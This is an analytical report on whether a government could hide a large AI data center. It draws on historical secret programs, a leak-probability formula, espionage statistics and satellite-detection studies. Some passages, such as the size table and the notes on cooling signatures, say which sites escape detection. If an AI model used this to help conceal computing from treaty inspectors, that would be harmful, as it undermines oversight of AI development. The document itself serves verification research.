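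The F-117, an attack aircraft shaped to evade radar, was an unacknowledged program, meaning that even its existence was classified. It first flew in 1981. The Air Force based it at a remote airfield in Nevada, flew it at night, and kept older A-7 jets there as a cover story for the pilots' work. The program was too big to keep completely secret. Newspapers and aviation magazines wrote about a "stealth fighter" throughout the 1980s, and when one crashed in a California forest in 1986, reporters could infer a good deal from the armed guards around the wreck. That same year a toy company sold a model kit of the plane that looked nothing like it. The Air Force finally confirmed the F-117 in November 1988, partly because it wanted to fly it by day. By then the public had known for several years that the plane existed, but its shape, which mattered more to Soviet radar designers, had stayed secret.

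### A mining ship and an office park

In 1968 a Soviet submarine sank in the Pacific, in about three miles of water. The CIA wanted to lift it, and ordered a ship more than 600 feet long that could lower a giant claw on a string of pipe. The agency needed a cover story to explain why the ship would sit in mid-ocean for weeks. The billionaire Howard Hughes lent his name, and his company said that the ship, the Glomar Explorer, would gather manganese ore from the seabed. The cover worked well because people already thought of Hughes as rich and secretive. It even led other companies to take seabed mining more seriously. During the salvage in the summer of 1974, Soviet vessels watched from close by, one of them for nearly two weeks, and left, apparently without understanding what they had seen. The crew brought up part of the submarine, but the rest broke off and sank.

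The secret came out through a burglary. In June 1974 thieves robbed a Hughes office in Los Angeles, and officials feared that they had taken a memo about the ship. The search for it brought in the FBI and the local police, so more people learned why the memo mattered. In February 1975 the Los Angeles Times printed a partly wrong version of the story. William Colby, then the CIA's director, telephoned and visited editors to ask them to hold the rest. Most agreed, including editors at The New York Times, whose reporter Seymour Hersh knew a lot about it. They kept silent for less than six weeks, until the columnist Jack Anderson broadcast the story on March 18. The CIA then gave up its plan to go back for the rest of the submarine. The ship gave its name to the "Glomar response", an agency's refusal to confirm or deny that records exist.

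The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites, disguised its headquarters as a corporate office park. The agency's existence was secret until 1992. In a journal, the NRO dates its search for a single site to the late 1980s. It built four towers with about a million square feet of space near Dulles airport outside Washington, behind a sign that said "Rockwell", the name of a big defense contractor. The complex was in plain view for more than three years. According to the Los Angeles Times' *White House Kept in Dark on $310-Million Spy Office*, Leon Panetta, who had been the White House budget director, did not know that it belonged to the government.

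The owner of a nearby restaurant told The Virginian-Pilot that any building over three stories out there had to involve the government, because nobody else would come. He had guessed only part of the secret, since Rockwell did plenty of government work and nothing pointed to spy satellites. About 3,000 NRO employees work at the site, according to the Center for Land Use Interpretation's *National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) Headquarters, Virginia*.

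Auditors exposed the headquarters project. In 1993 the heads of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked their staff for an inventory of all intelligence buildings, and in spring 1994 the staff began to examine the headquarters closely. The hearing record, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *NRO Headquarters Project* (1995), shows that the senators had known of the project but not its size or cost. The NRO had put the money into the "base" part of its budget, a lump sum for continuing expenses, although Congress had told intelligence programs to itemize everything. At a staff briefing in 1992, NRO officials gave a price of $175 per square foot, which works out to $186 million. One of the NRO's own charts listed $347 million in 1994.

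President Clinton declassified the building that August, and the senators held a public hearing two days later. A former NRO director insisted that he had kept the committee informed. The committee's chairman, Dennis DeConcini, conceded that it should have asked more questions. House members were much calmer, and some told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that DeConcini was feuding with the CIA's director and using the affair to embarrass him. Exposing the building did not require a leak. The cover hid it from neighbors and probably from most journalists, but not from someone who had a security clearance and a list of properties.

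### Secret computers beside open ones

In a March 2012 Wired article, the journalist James Bamford described two ways that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes foreign communications, has hidden computers. The agency had developed a classified supercomputer for codebreaking at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee town that the Manhattan Project built. About 300 people worked on it in a $41 million building called the Multiprogram Research Facility. On the same grounds, the national laboratory ran a public supercomputer, Jaguar, that was for a time the fastest in the world.

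Oak Ridge was an excellent hiding place because neighbors already expected heavy power lines and cooling equipment there, and a computer engineer who took a job there did not have to explain it. Both machines grew out of a public government effort, begun in 2004, to build much faster computers. Bamford learned about the secret machine from former officials. His account of what it could do relies on a few of them, and the NSA did not confirm it.

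The Utah data center, by contrast, had a public groundbreaking in January 2011. Officials said it would support the nation's cybersecurity, but Bamford's sources said it would store intercepted messages on a huge scale and help decode them. He reported a cost of $2 billion and a power supply of 65 MW, about twice what the billion-dollar AI site would need. The agency probably had to admit that the site existed, since a project of that size needed local contractors and a town willing to supply water.

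The Salt Lake Tribune asked the town of Bluffdale for the water bills of the NSA's data center there. The NSA objected that anyone who knew how much water the site used could work out how much computing it did, but it could not classify the town's records. In 2014, Utah's records committee ordered the town to release the figures.

### The supercomputers missing from the list

Twice a year a group of computer scientists publishes the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. Operators voluntarily submit their results on a standard test called Linpack, which solves a very large set of equations. For years the Chinese government competed eagerly. Its news agency even published photographs of a prototype of Tianhe-3, a planned "exascale" machine, meaning one capable of a billion billion calculations per second, according to TOP500's *Prototypes of China's Exascale Supercomputers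 Point to Some New Realities*.

Then the announcements stopped. In April 2021 a contact at a Chinese computing center told The Next Platform, a trade publication, that a machine had reached exascale in tests the month before. The contact was unhappy that so much engineering work would get no recognition abroad. The publication confirmed only in October that there were two such machines, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, at different sites and with different Chinese-designed processors. No country had announced an exascale computer by then. Neither machine appeared in the November ranking.

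Their builders revealed some details when they entered research done on OceanLight for the Gordon Bell Prize, the field's most coveted award, because the papers had to describe the computer. Lockwood's reference page on the machine uses such sources to list the processor's speed, cores and memory. The sources differ only slightly on the number of processors, from 107,136 to 107,520. The speed of the whole system was less certain. The Next Platform's first report gave both machines a peak of about 1.3 exaflops (the unit for exascale speeds). Data Center Dynamics' *More details slip out about China's two secret exascale supercomputers* then reported a conference talk by the analyst David Kahaner, who put Tianhe-3 at 1.7 exaflops, about 30% higher. Jack Dongarra, a founder of the TOP500, told the South China Morning Post's *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500* that without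 test results the performance "remains a mystery".

American sanctions are the most likely reason for the silence. In April 2021 the US government restricted trade with the organizations behind both machines. Dongarra has said that Chinese researchers told him they were not allowed to submit results, and that the purpose was to avoid American attention. A domestic Chinese ranking also left the machines out, according to Data Center Dynamics' *China publishes list of its most powerful supercomputers*. But a government determined to conceal the computers would probably not have let their users compete for an international prize. The case is therefore weak evidence of how long China could hide a supercomputer if it tried. It does show how much researchers wanted credit, since one complained to a journalist and others published.

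In June 2026 China returned to the ranking and took first place with LineShine, a previously unlisted machine in Shenzhen. It reached 2.2 exaflops and draws 42 MW, more than the billion-dollar AI site would. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* quotes an industry analyst who was surprised by the disclosure, not the speed. The operators still have not named the processor's designer or the factory that made it. The TOP500 (2026) list for November has no other large new system from China.

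### The chip machine in Shenzhen

Chinese officials had a stronger reason to hide the machine described in Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025). Chipmakers print the finest circuits on AI chips using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which relies on very short-wavelength light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, which cost around $250 million each, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had finished a working prototype in early 2025. The prototype generated EUV light but had not yet made a usable chip. The government's target for doing so was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

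Security was strict even by the standards of Los Alamos. One engineer who had worked at ASML received an identity card in a false name along with his signing bonus. Inside the compound he recognized former colleagues, and managers told him to call them by their false names too. Huawei, the electronics company that coordinates the wider effort, keeps its teams apart so that none knows what the others are doing. Some employees sleep on site during the week, and those on sensitive work have limited access to their phones. The project gets parts by salvaging old ASML machines and sometimes by buying through chains of intermediary companies.

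Even so, outsiders could see a lot of activity around it. Recruiters from Huawei had been approaching ASML's Chinese staff since at least 2020. A former head of light-source technology at ASML now led a team in Shanghai that had filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. A state optics institute advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers on its website, and used ASML equipment was still being sold at auction in China in October 2025. Outsiders could tell from all this that China was working hard on EUV, which was public policy anyway, but not whether a complete machine existed.

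ASML's chief executive said in April 2025 that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. If Reuters' sources are right, the prototype was already running. He may have meant a commercial product, and ASML needed 18 years to get from its first prototype to chips for sale. Still, he gave no sign of knowing how far the project had come, even though ASML was the rival best placed to know.

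Reuters got the central facts from two people who knew about the project, and others confirmed parts of the story. The Chinese government did not respond, and nobody has shown the machine in public, so its exact state is uncertain. The two sources knew about the recruiting, the size of the machine, its remaining faults and the official deadline, which is far more than one isolated team should have known. But someone in a compartmented project always has to know what several teams are doing, so that the parts fit together. Thousands of engineers worked in the wider effort.

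The result could matter more for AI than any single hidden data center, because a country that makes its own advanced chips can supply a secret site without placing an order that a foreign company might notice.

### A building site and a theory

On January 30, 2025, the Financial Times reported that the Chinese military was building a complex about 30 kilometers southwest of Beijing. Report's *China building huge new wartime military command center in Beijing* (2025) summarizes the main findings. The site covers roughly 1,500 acres, and US intelligence officials believed it would be a wartime command center far larger than the Pentagon. Guards kept people away, and AsiaNews' *A military command centre 10 times larger than the Pentagon* (2025) mentions a ban on drones and photographs.

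None of that hid the construction. A former US government imagery analyst counted more than 100 cranes and saw possible underground passages, according to Next Wave Wire's *Beijing's Vast New 'Military City' Draws Scrutiny From Washington* (2026). Al Jazeera's *مدينة عسكرية قرب بكين.. صور ترصد توسع مجمع قيادي صيني ضخم* (2026) compared satellite pictures from January 2023 and May 2026, which show that large concrete buildings have replaced villages and farmland. Fewer cranes were at work by April 2026. Beijing has not acknowledged a military purpose. American officials infer that the site is a command center from the deep excavations and presumably from unpublished intelligence.

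Joe Webster of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research group, goes further. His *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* suggests that the complex could hide a data center for training AGI. The complex is huge and heavily guarded, a command center would explain the guards, and a nearby lake could provide cooling and mask some of the heat. Webster says he found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there.

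Webster's case shows that the site would be suitable, as many large military bases would be. His comparison of the 1,500 acres with about 92 acres for Meta's planned data center in Louisiana is misleading, because 92 acres is roughly the floor area of Meta's buildings, and the land there covers 2,250 acres. He adds that a government with a secret program would hide the evidence. That is true, but a lack of evidence still doesn't support the theory. A new high-capacity power line or rows of cooling units at the site would make the theory more credible. For now, the AI purpose is a guess, and even the building's main purpose is uncertain.

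### The programs that never came to light

The table includes only programs whose secrets came out, or at least enough of them for people to write about, so it is a poor guide to a new program's chances of staying hidden. A program that began in 2005 and is still secret would be missing from the "time hidden" column, so the column can leave out the longest periods of secrecy.

Some big programs did stay out of the official record for decades. HEXAGON, a successor to CORONA, flew from 1971 to 1986, and more than a thousand people worked on its cameras at a factory in Connecticut. Day recounts in *The invisible Big Bird* that the NRO's leaders wanted to reveal HEXAGON and another satellite program in 1997, but the government didn't do so until 2011. Space enthusiasts had pieced together a fair amount by then, but a historian who relied on official disclosures in 2010 would have missed one of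 the most expensive spy satellites of the Cold War.

The record can also make secrecy look better than it was, since foreign intelligence services rarely announce what they find. The public did not learn of the U-2 for more than five years, but Soviet radar operators had followed it for most of that time. The Western public did not learn for about sixty years that the Soviet agent George Koval had reported on the atomic plants. Officials may well still count other programs as successes because the spies who got into them have never said so.

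Governments also choose much of what historians get to read. The CIA was willing to publish a book about a plane that Lockheed delivered on time and under budget, though it released a fuller text only after someone filed a request in 2005. It has less reason to disclose a program that failed or broke the law.

So these cases don't support a success rate, such as "half of billion-dollar programs stay secret for five years". They are more useful as a list of ways programs get found. Even that list leans toward conspicuous programs, such as those with odd-looking planes or towers in the Virginia countryside. Any secret computing program missing from the record is more likely to resemble the one at Oak Ridge, which sat inside a laboratory full of computers and became public because former officials talked to a journalist.

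## How often secrets leak as more people share them

The success rate of hidden programs cannot be worked out from the historical record, but a few researchers have tried to calculate how much harder a secret becomes to keep as more people learn it. The best-known attempt, *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016), began as an argument against conspiracy theories. If NASA had faked the moon landings, its whole workforce, which peaked at 411,000 people in 1965, might have had to keep quiet. Grimes calculated at least a 95% chance that somebody would have revealed the hoax within four years.

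His formula is:

L = 1 − exp(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

Here N is the number of people who know the secret, t is the time in years, and p is the chance that a given one of them exposes it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. L is the chance that the secret comes out within t years, and exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

The innermost part, (1 − p)^N, is the chance that all N people keep quiet for a year. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one leaks the secret, and Grimes treats the result as the average number of exposures per year. The rest is the standard formula for rare events that happen independently at a steady rate.

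Grimes sets p, the chance that any one person exposes the secret in a given year, at 4.09 × 10⁻⁶, or about four in a million. With 10,000 people, the yearly rate is 0.040. Over five years that adds up to 0.20, which gives a 1 − exp(−0.20), or about 18%, chance of a leak. For 1,000 people, the five-year chance is about 2%. For 130,000, slightly more than the Manhattan Project employed at its peak, it is 87%. For small groups, the chance is very close to p times the number of people times the number of years, so doubling the number of people adds as much risk as doubling the time. Keeping the risk under 5% limits a program to about 2,500 people for five years, or half as many for ten.

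### Where "four in a million" comes from

Grimes derived p from three American scandals. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, an NSA program that collected internet communications. In 1972 Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. In 1998 Frederic Whitehurst exposed unsound forensic work at the FBI. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did, and solved for p. The result was four in a million for PRISM (30,000 people over six years), nearly the same for Tuskegee (6,700 people over 25 years), and 245 in a million for the FBI case (500 people over six years).

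He chose the lowest figure to favor the conspirators. With the highest, a secret shared by 1,000 people has a 66% chance of coming out within five years, instead of 2%.

The headcounts are the least reliable part of the estimate. The figure for PRISM is the NSA's entire staff. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that this includes the janitors, and that perhaps only hundreds or tens of people knew. If 300 people knew, p becomes a hundred times larger, and the 1,000-person secret has an 81% chance of coming out. Robbins also objects that Grimes had no data on secrets that were kept. Including them would lower p. Grimes admits that bias but thinks his inflated headcounts more than make up for it. He may be right, but three cases are too few to tell.

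The original paper also had a calculus error. Its curves for groups that shrink as members die showed the chance of exposure eventually falling, even though a revealed secret can't become secret again. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixes this by integrating the yearly rate over time. The results for groups of constant size don't change.

A smaller remaining flaw is that the yearly rate can never exceed 1, which limits the chance of exposure within one year to 63%, however many people know. The answer therefore depends on the unit of time. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) uses the same model with weeks as the unit, which gives the 130,000-person secret a 92% chance of coming out in five years instead of 87%. For a few thousand people the difference is negligible.

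More importantly, all three secrets were abuses, and the insiders who exposed them objected to what their employers were doing. An engineer working on a lawful military computer has less reason to go to the press and could go to prison for it. That suggests a lower p for a government AI project, though people also talk out of pride, as they did about China's supercomputers. Talking also doesn't always expose a secret. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors over about five years, and they ignored him.

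The formula also leaves out discovery by outsiders, such as the Senate staff who examined the spy satellite headquarters. L measures only public exposure, so it does not change if a spy copies a program's model weights and nobody finds out.

So the percentages deserve little trust, even as rough guides. The structure of the formula is more useful, because it multiplies the number of people who know the secret by the number of years they have to keep it.

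### Americans who spied

Researchers have far more data on spies than Grimes had on scandals. The US Defense Department set up its Personnel and Security Research Center in 1986, after the arrest of John Walker, a Navy radioman who had spied for about 20 years. The center keeps a database of Americans who spied or tried to, including some who fled or died before a trial. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) analyzes 209 of them, grouped by when they began.

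| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Stopped before passing anything on | 6 | 29 | 19 |
| Spied for five years or more | 25 | 19 | 12 |
| Held no clearance at the start | 12 | 21 | 29 |
| Money as main motive | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Loyalty to another country or cause as main motive | 15 | 13 | 24 |

Of the 155 who passed something on, 56 (more than a third) kept going for at least five years. Herbig finds the decline in long careers heartening, but some of it may not be real, because this table, like the one of hidden programs, omits cases nobody has found yet. For example, Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Velazquez in 1983. She became a lawyer for several US agencies, and the public learned of her recruitment only in 2013.

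Money was the main motive for about half of the 209 spies. Among those who began after 1990, loyalty to another country or cause was almost as common. Coercion was the main motive in only five cases, all from before 1980. These counts are approximate because coders inferred motives mostly from press reports and court papers, and many spies had several motives. The counts of 120 volunteers and 87 recruits are probably more reliable. Keeping foreign recruiters away from staff would therefore not have stopped the volunteers, who made up more than half of the spies.

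The database is much less informative about leaks to the press. It records only seven disclosures to the American public, all by people who began after 1990, and prosecutors pursued few leakers before 2009.

It also ends in 2015, but the recruiting has continued. *Espionage in 2025 Wasn't Cold War Theater* (2026), from the security-clearance trade site ClearanceJobs, describes Chinese agents befriending clearance holders on LinkedIn and approaching US Navy personnel directly.

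### One known spy per two million people

Calculating a rate from these cases requires a count of the people who could have spied. At the end of Herbig's period, 4,249,053 people held US clearances, 1.36 million of them Top Secret, according to FAS's *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink*. Nobody has a good count for most of the Cold War, though FAS thinks the total in the Cold War's last decade was similar to or higher than in 2010.

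Of the 209 people in Herbig's database, 138 held a clearance when they began spying, an average of two a year over 69 years. If about four million people held clearances throughout, roughly one in two million became a known spy each year. Ninety-five of the 138 had Top Secret clearances or higher. Based on 2015 headcounts, people at that level were nearly five times as likely to appear in the database as people with lower clearances. They had more valuable secrets to sell, but their employers may also have watched them more closely.

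The headcount could easily be off by a factor of two. ClearanceJobs puts the number of people eligible for access to classified information at about 5.5 million in early fiscal 2026, but only 2.2 to 2.4 million of them had jobs that gave them access. Official records are also poor. For *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), GAO, which audits for Congress, checked 305 clearance statistics from seven agencies, including headcounts and processing times, and found 63% of them inaccurate or incomplete.

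The number of spies is far less certain than the number of cleared people. Herbig says there are undoubtedly more cases that nobody has uncovered. The center's successive reports covered 117 people in 1992, 150 in 2002, 173 in 2008 and 209 in 2017. Some of the people added had begun spying decades earlier. The later reports also use a wider definition that counts more leaks and export violations, so the discovery of old spies explains only part of the growth.

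Suppose a secret program has 10,000 cleared people for five years. At the known rate, the chance of at least one spy among them is about 2.5%. If nine spies escape notice for every one who is caught, the chance rises to 22%. No one knows the true ratio of uncaught to caught spies, and it could differ greatly between a navy supply office and a weapons laboratory.

Average spying rates probably understate the risk for a program that rivals badly want to infiltrate. At one spy per two million people a year, a workforce of the Manhattan Project's peak size would be expected to include about 0.2 spies over three years, but Soviet intelligence had at least five sources inside the project. The Soviet Union was then an ally with many American sympathizers, but sympathy probably doesn't explain all of a twenty-five-fold gap. Moscow valued the atomic bomb more than almost any other American secret,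 and a rival might value an advanced AI model as highly now.

### What growth adds besides people

A larger program needs more suppliers, and their employees may never have gone through a background check. In the mid-1980s Randy Jeffries was a messenger at the Acme Reporting Company in Washington, which transcribed testimony for congressional committees, some of it Top Secret. He had no clearance. About two months into the job, he took home classified pages he was supposed to destroy and offered them to Soviet officials. It then emerged that Acme had lied to government inspectors about its security. These failures had little to do with how well the committees' own staff kept secrets.

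Suppliers also bring their own habits, which can conflict with secrecy. John Reece Roth, an emeritus physics professor in Tennessee, was a subcontractor on an Air Force drone project. He insisted on giving the work to graduate students from China and Iran, although he had been told this was illegal, and he took research documents with him to China. The information was restricted but not classified. University researchers are used to choosing their own students and sharing results, and an AI project that drew on universities would have plenty of people with these habits.

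A larger staff also has more friends and relatives. A friend or family member recruited 30 of the 87 recruits in Herbig's data, and 21 of the 62 spies without clearances worked with somebody who had access. Tai-Shen Kuo, a furniture importer in Louisiana, befriended a retired Air Force officer at his country club and later befriended a weapons analyst at the Pentagon. He gave a Chinese intelligence contact what both told him, though the analyst thought his information was going to Taiwan. Grimes's formula treats people as independent, so it doesn't account for one outsider cultivating several of them. These connections also help investigators. The FBI found Kuo's name in another suspect's address book and arrested him at the retired officer's house.

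The number of people who know a secret keeps rising even if the workforce doesn't. Suppose a program has 1,000 posts and replaces a tenth of its staff every year. After ten years, about 2,000 people know the secret, half of them former staff. With Grimes's low value of p and the corrected formula, the chance of exposure over the decade is about 6%, compared with 4% if nobody had left. People who leave may also be angry. Jeffrey Charlton, a Lockheed engineer unhappy with his retirement terms, kept classified documents on Navy stealth and antisubmarine programs and tried to sell them for $100,000 in an FBI sting. Ten of the spies without clearances could sell only what they remembered from earlier jobs.

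Dividing a project into compartments lowers the risk of a leak, because Grimes's N should include only people who know enough to give the secret away. If one in twenty of the 130,000 people knows what the program is for, the five-year risk of a leak falls from 87% to 12%. This is probably why the Army could employ so many people on the bomb without the public finding out.

AI computing sites may benefit from this more than bomb factories did. A site with ten times as many chips needs more builders, guards and suppliers, but not ten times as many researchers who understand the training methods. As a site grows, the risk of exposing its existence would then rise faster than the risk of exposing the work done there, at least until the results became valuable enough for a foreign intelligence service to spend years targeting a single researcher.

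### Hiding technology against detection technology

None of these calculations accounts for improvements in concealment or detection. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model such improvements for countries that try to build nuclear weapons in secret. They score concealment and detection, then subtract the detection score from the concealment score. A positive result favors the country hiding its program.

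Concealment starts at 20 and rises along an S-shaped curve toward a ceiling of 120. It rises because commercial tools such as 3D printing and AI keep improving, regardless of demand for nuclear weapons. Detection starts at 50 and jumps by 5 points in year three and by 4 in year seven. Allison and Herzog chose jumps because governments have tended to improve detection after a shock. For example, inspectors got broader powers after the 1991 discovery of Iraq's large hidden nuclear program.

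The gap determines the chance that the world detects an attempt:

chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + exp(0.4 × gap))

Detection is 98% likely when hiders are 10 points behind, 55% likely when the scores are equal, and 12% likely when hiders are 10 points ahead. The chance of detection therefore depends almost entirely on when hiders catch up. That takes a little more than six years if concealment tools keep improving at their recent pace, and about one year if they improve as fast as the fastest recent AI progress.

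In the model, the chance that somebody starts a secret weapons program is about 5% a year. In one variant, this chance rises to as much as four times that level once hiders are far ahead, because more governments would be tempted. Another variant adds three large, early improvements in detection. The table shows the chance of at least one undetected attempt in ten years.

| Early growth of concealment tools | Basic model | More governments tempted | Better detection | Both |
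|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3 years | 16% | 16% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Doubling every 25 months | 23% | 30% | 12% | 12% |
| Doubling every 7 months | 33% | 76% | 32% | 59% |

The basic model's figures understate the chance that a particular program would stay hidden, because most of the time nobody attempts one. In the model, the expected number of attempts is half of one per decade. About a third of attempts go undetected at the slowest pace and four-fifths at the fastest.

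Allison and Herzog describe the scores as a way to structure the analysis, not as a forecast, and they chose many of the numbers because they seemed plausible. The results are sensitive to some of these choices, such as the assumption that detection never falls below 10%. They also find that improving detection two years earlier helps more than doubling the size of the improvement, because the odds change sharply around the crossing point.

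The model also tests each attempt only once, against the detection technology available at the time. A program that has to stay hidden for ten years would face every later improvement in detection too, and anyone with better software could search old satellite pictures. The model therefore probably overestimates the chance that a computing site would stay hidden.

The comparison with computing is also loose because a large AI site needs megawatts of power, whereas a country can assemble a bomb in a small laboratory. Allison and Herzog expect AI to make the rest of a weapons program smaller as well. Newer chips do get more computing out of the same power supply, as at Google's site in Omaha. A government could therefore hide a fixed amount of computing in a smaller building every few years, but it would have to continue building to keep up with the leading companies.

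## Trials of finding data centers from outside

Allison and Herzog had to guess how quickly detection would improve. Studies of data centers give direct evidence, mostly from satellite images, of what outsiders can already find. But nearly all the sites studied belong to companies that made little effort to hide them, so the results mainly show how well detection works without serious attempts at concealment.

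### What shows from above

From above, a warehouse and the main hall of a data center both look like big, pale boxes with flat roofs, so analysts tell them apart by what is around the building. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study by a trained imagery analyst, says that a warehouse has only trucks and loading areas along its edges. A data center usually has cooling towers, which have a few very wide fans, or air-cooled chillers, which are smaller boxes with many small fans. Its backup generators are plain boxes in neat rows, with no fans. Its substation is usually in the open, but in China it is often inside a building, so Epoch AI looks for the cables coming out of the building.

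Most of these features show up only in images with pixels of 50 centimeters or less, and the smallest fans only at 30 centimeters or less. The free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have ten-meter pixels, which are far too coarse. Sharp commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. China covers about 9.6 million square kilometers, so one sharp picture of the whole country would cost more than $140 million even at the lowest price. Private analysts therefore buy images of places they already suspect.

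Outside observers can learn a lot about a data center once they know where it is. The Federation's study follows a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, through free images from 2024 and 2025. In April 2025 its builder, Khazna, announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, photographs taken from a hired plane in spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, though the company had been offered permits for 15. xAI removed the extra turbines after public complaints.

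The best time to look is during construction, when the site changes from month to month. Before the roof goes on, a picture of the foundations may even show how many rows of computers the builders have planned. Once the building is finished, the roof hides the contents, and the main visible sign of activity may be cars in the parking lot. The study concludes that ordinary satellite images are good for following a known site but badly suited to finding an unknown one, because the buildings can look too generic.

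### Missile silos in the desert

Outside analysts have, however, found secret government construction without a known location to start from. In June 2021, Decker Eveleth and Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute in California reported finding 119 nearly identical building sites in commercial satellite images of the desert near Yumen, in western China. The sites lay in a grid, a few kilometers apart, and many had domes that matched the covers at a known Chinese missile training area. They concluded that China was building silos for long-range nuclear missiles. Within weeks, Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists found a second field near Hami, with about 110 silos planned. A researcher at the US Air Force's Air University reported a third in August.

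The Chinese government had announced none of this, and some Chinese commentators insisted that the first field was a wind farm. The domes hid the work inside each hole but made the holes much easier to recognize. After the second discovery, US Strategic Command said on Twitter that the public had found what the command had been saying all along. American intelligence had probably seen the silos earlier and had not released the pictures.

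A single data center would be harder to find this way, because it can stand in an industrial park among other large buildings. More than a hundred matching domes in an empty desert form a pattern that almost nothing else produces, and once analysts had seen one field, they knew what to look for in the next. The silos still show that a remote location can make a project easier to find, and that a few people outside government can expose a military program costing billions.

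### Epoch's map

Epoch AI runs the largest public search for AI data centers. Its researchers usually start from a news story, a company announcement or an older list, then use images and permits to find the exact place. In one case, they knew only that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, so they searched free images for a large patch of cleared land and matched the shape of the buildings there to an Amazon site they knew in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident. While looking for part of a Meta data center in Ohio, they noticed new Amazon and Microsoft data centers nearby.

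In November 2025 the map covered about 15% of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. That would be about three million of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips that Epoch AI has counted. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page gives a share of 44% in September 2026, across 86 sites. By December 3 the share was 46%, with an uncertainty range of 30% to 79%.

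Most of the missing half is probably in ordinary data centers that nobody has mapped yet. Epoch looks for the largest sites first and began with the United States, and the share it has found tripled in about a year because its staff kept looking. Some of the rest could be in hidden data centers, but the survey provides no way to distinguish those from ordinary ones that haven't been mapped, so the size of the missing half doesn't measure how much satellites fail to see.

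Epoch estimates a data center's power by counting cooling units and measuring their fans, and its estimates are fairly good for known sites. When it could check an estimate against another figure, such as a known number of chips, the estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure. Analysts sometimes misread the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled units for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for the building. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet one building can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space.

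### How small is too small

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published a classifier, a program that labels images of buildings as data centers or not. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the classifier recognized every data center in its sample with more than 10 MW of power and missed all four below that, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. One of the 0.5 MW sites was a university cluster.

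Four sites are a very small sample. A program that could recognize half of all small data centers would still miss all four about one time in sixteen. The program missed no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, but the sample may not have included any of that size. Recognizing a data center in a picture is also easier than searching a country for one. If a country had a million sizable buildings and the program wrongly flagged 1% of the ordinary ones, someone would have to check about 10,000 false leads.

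Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, combined this result with data on cooling equipment to estimate how detection changes with size. They wanted to know whether inspectors could enforce a treaty limiting AI, but a journalist or a spy agency would look for the same physical signs.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling outside | If nobody hides it | If the operator hides it |
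|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Large plant, hard to mistake | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but possible |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Mostly detectable | Could stay hidden |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | Much harder to detect | Harder still |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Nothing distinctive to find | Nothing distinctive to find |

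The difference between sites with 10,000 and 1,000 H100-equivalents comes mostly from cooling. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into a building of about 2,000 square meters. A row of cooling towers beside it would look odd, because only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have one. A site with 1,000 can use the same chillers as a hotel. The smallest site in the table fits in a 12-meter shipping container.

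This reasoning is slightly oversimplified, since some very large AI sites, including Abilene, use air-cooled chillers instead of cooling towers. But a 10 MW site would need many chillers, and long rows of them beside a small building are also conspicuous.

Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10,000 figure rests only on Clymer's analysis, which shows that sites of that size can be detected but does not establish that smaller ones would escape detection. An intelligence agency with better cameras may be able to find much smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten also call the effects of deliberate hiding under-investigated, so the last column of the table is closer to informed judgment than to measurement.

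### Where the billion-dollar site falls

The billion-dollar site has 30,000 H100-equivalents, about three times the 10,000 line and a third of the next one up. Its total power of 32 to 37 MW is well above the range where Clymer's program failed. If its owner took no special care to hide it, analysts who looked at the right area should recognize it.

Epoch AI already tracks sites not much bigger. It lists *CoreWeave Marble NC*, a data center in North Carolina, at 36 MW, 43,000 H100-equivalents and a cost of $1.4 billion. But Epoch took the power figure from a public disclosure and used images to check the state of construction. The first building at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is also close in size, at 42 MW and $1.6 billion.

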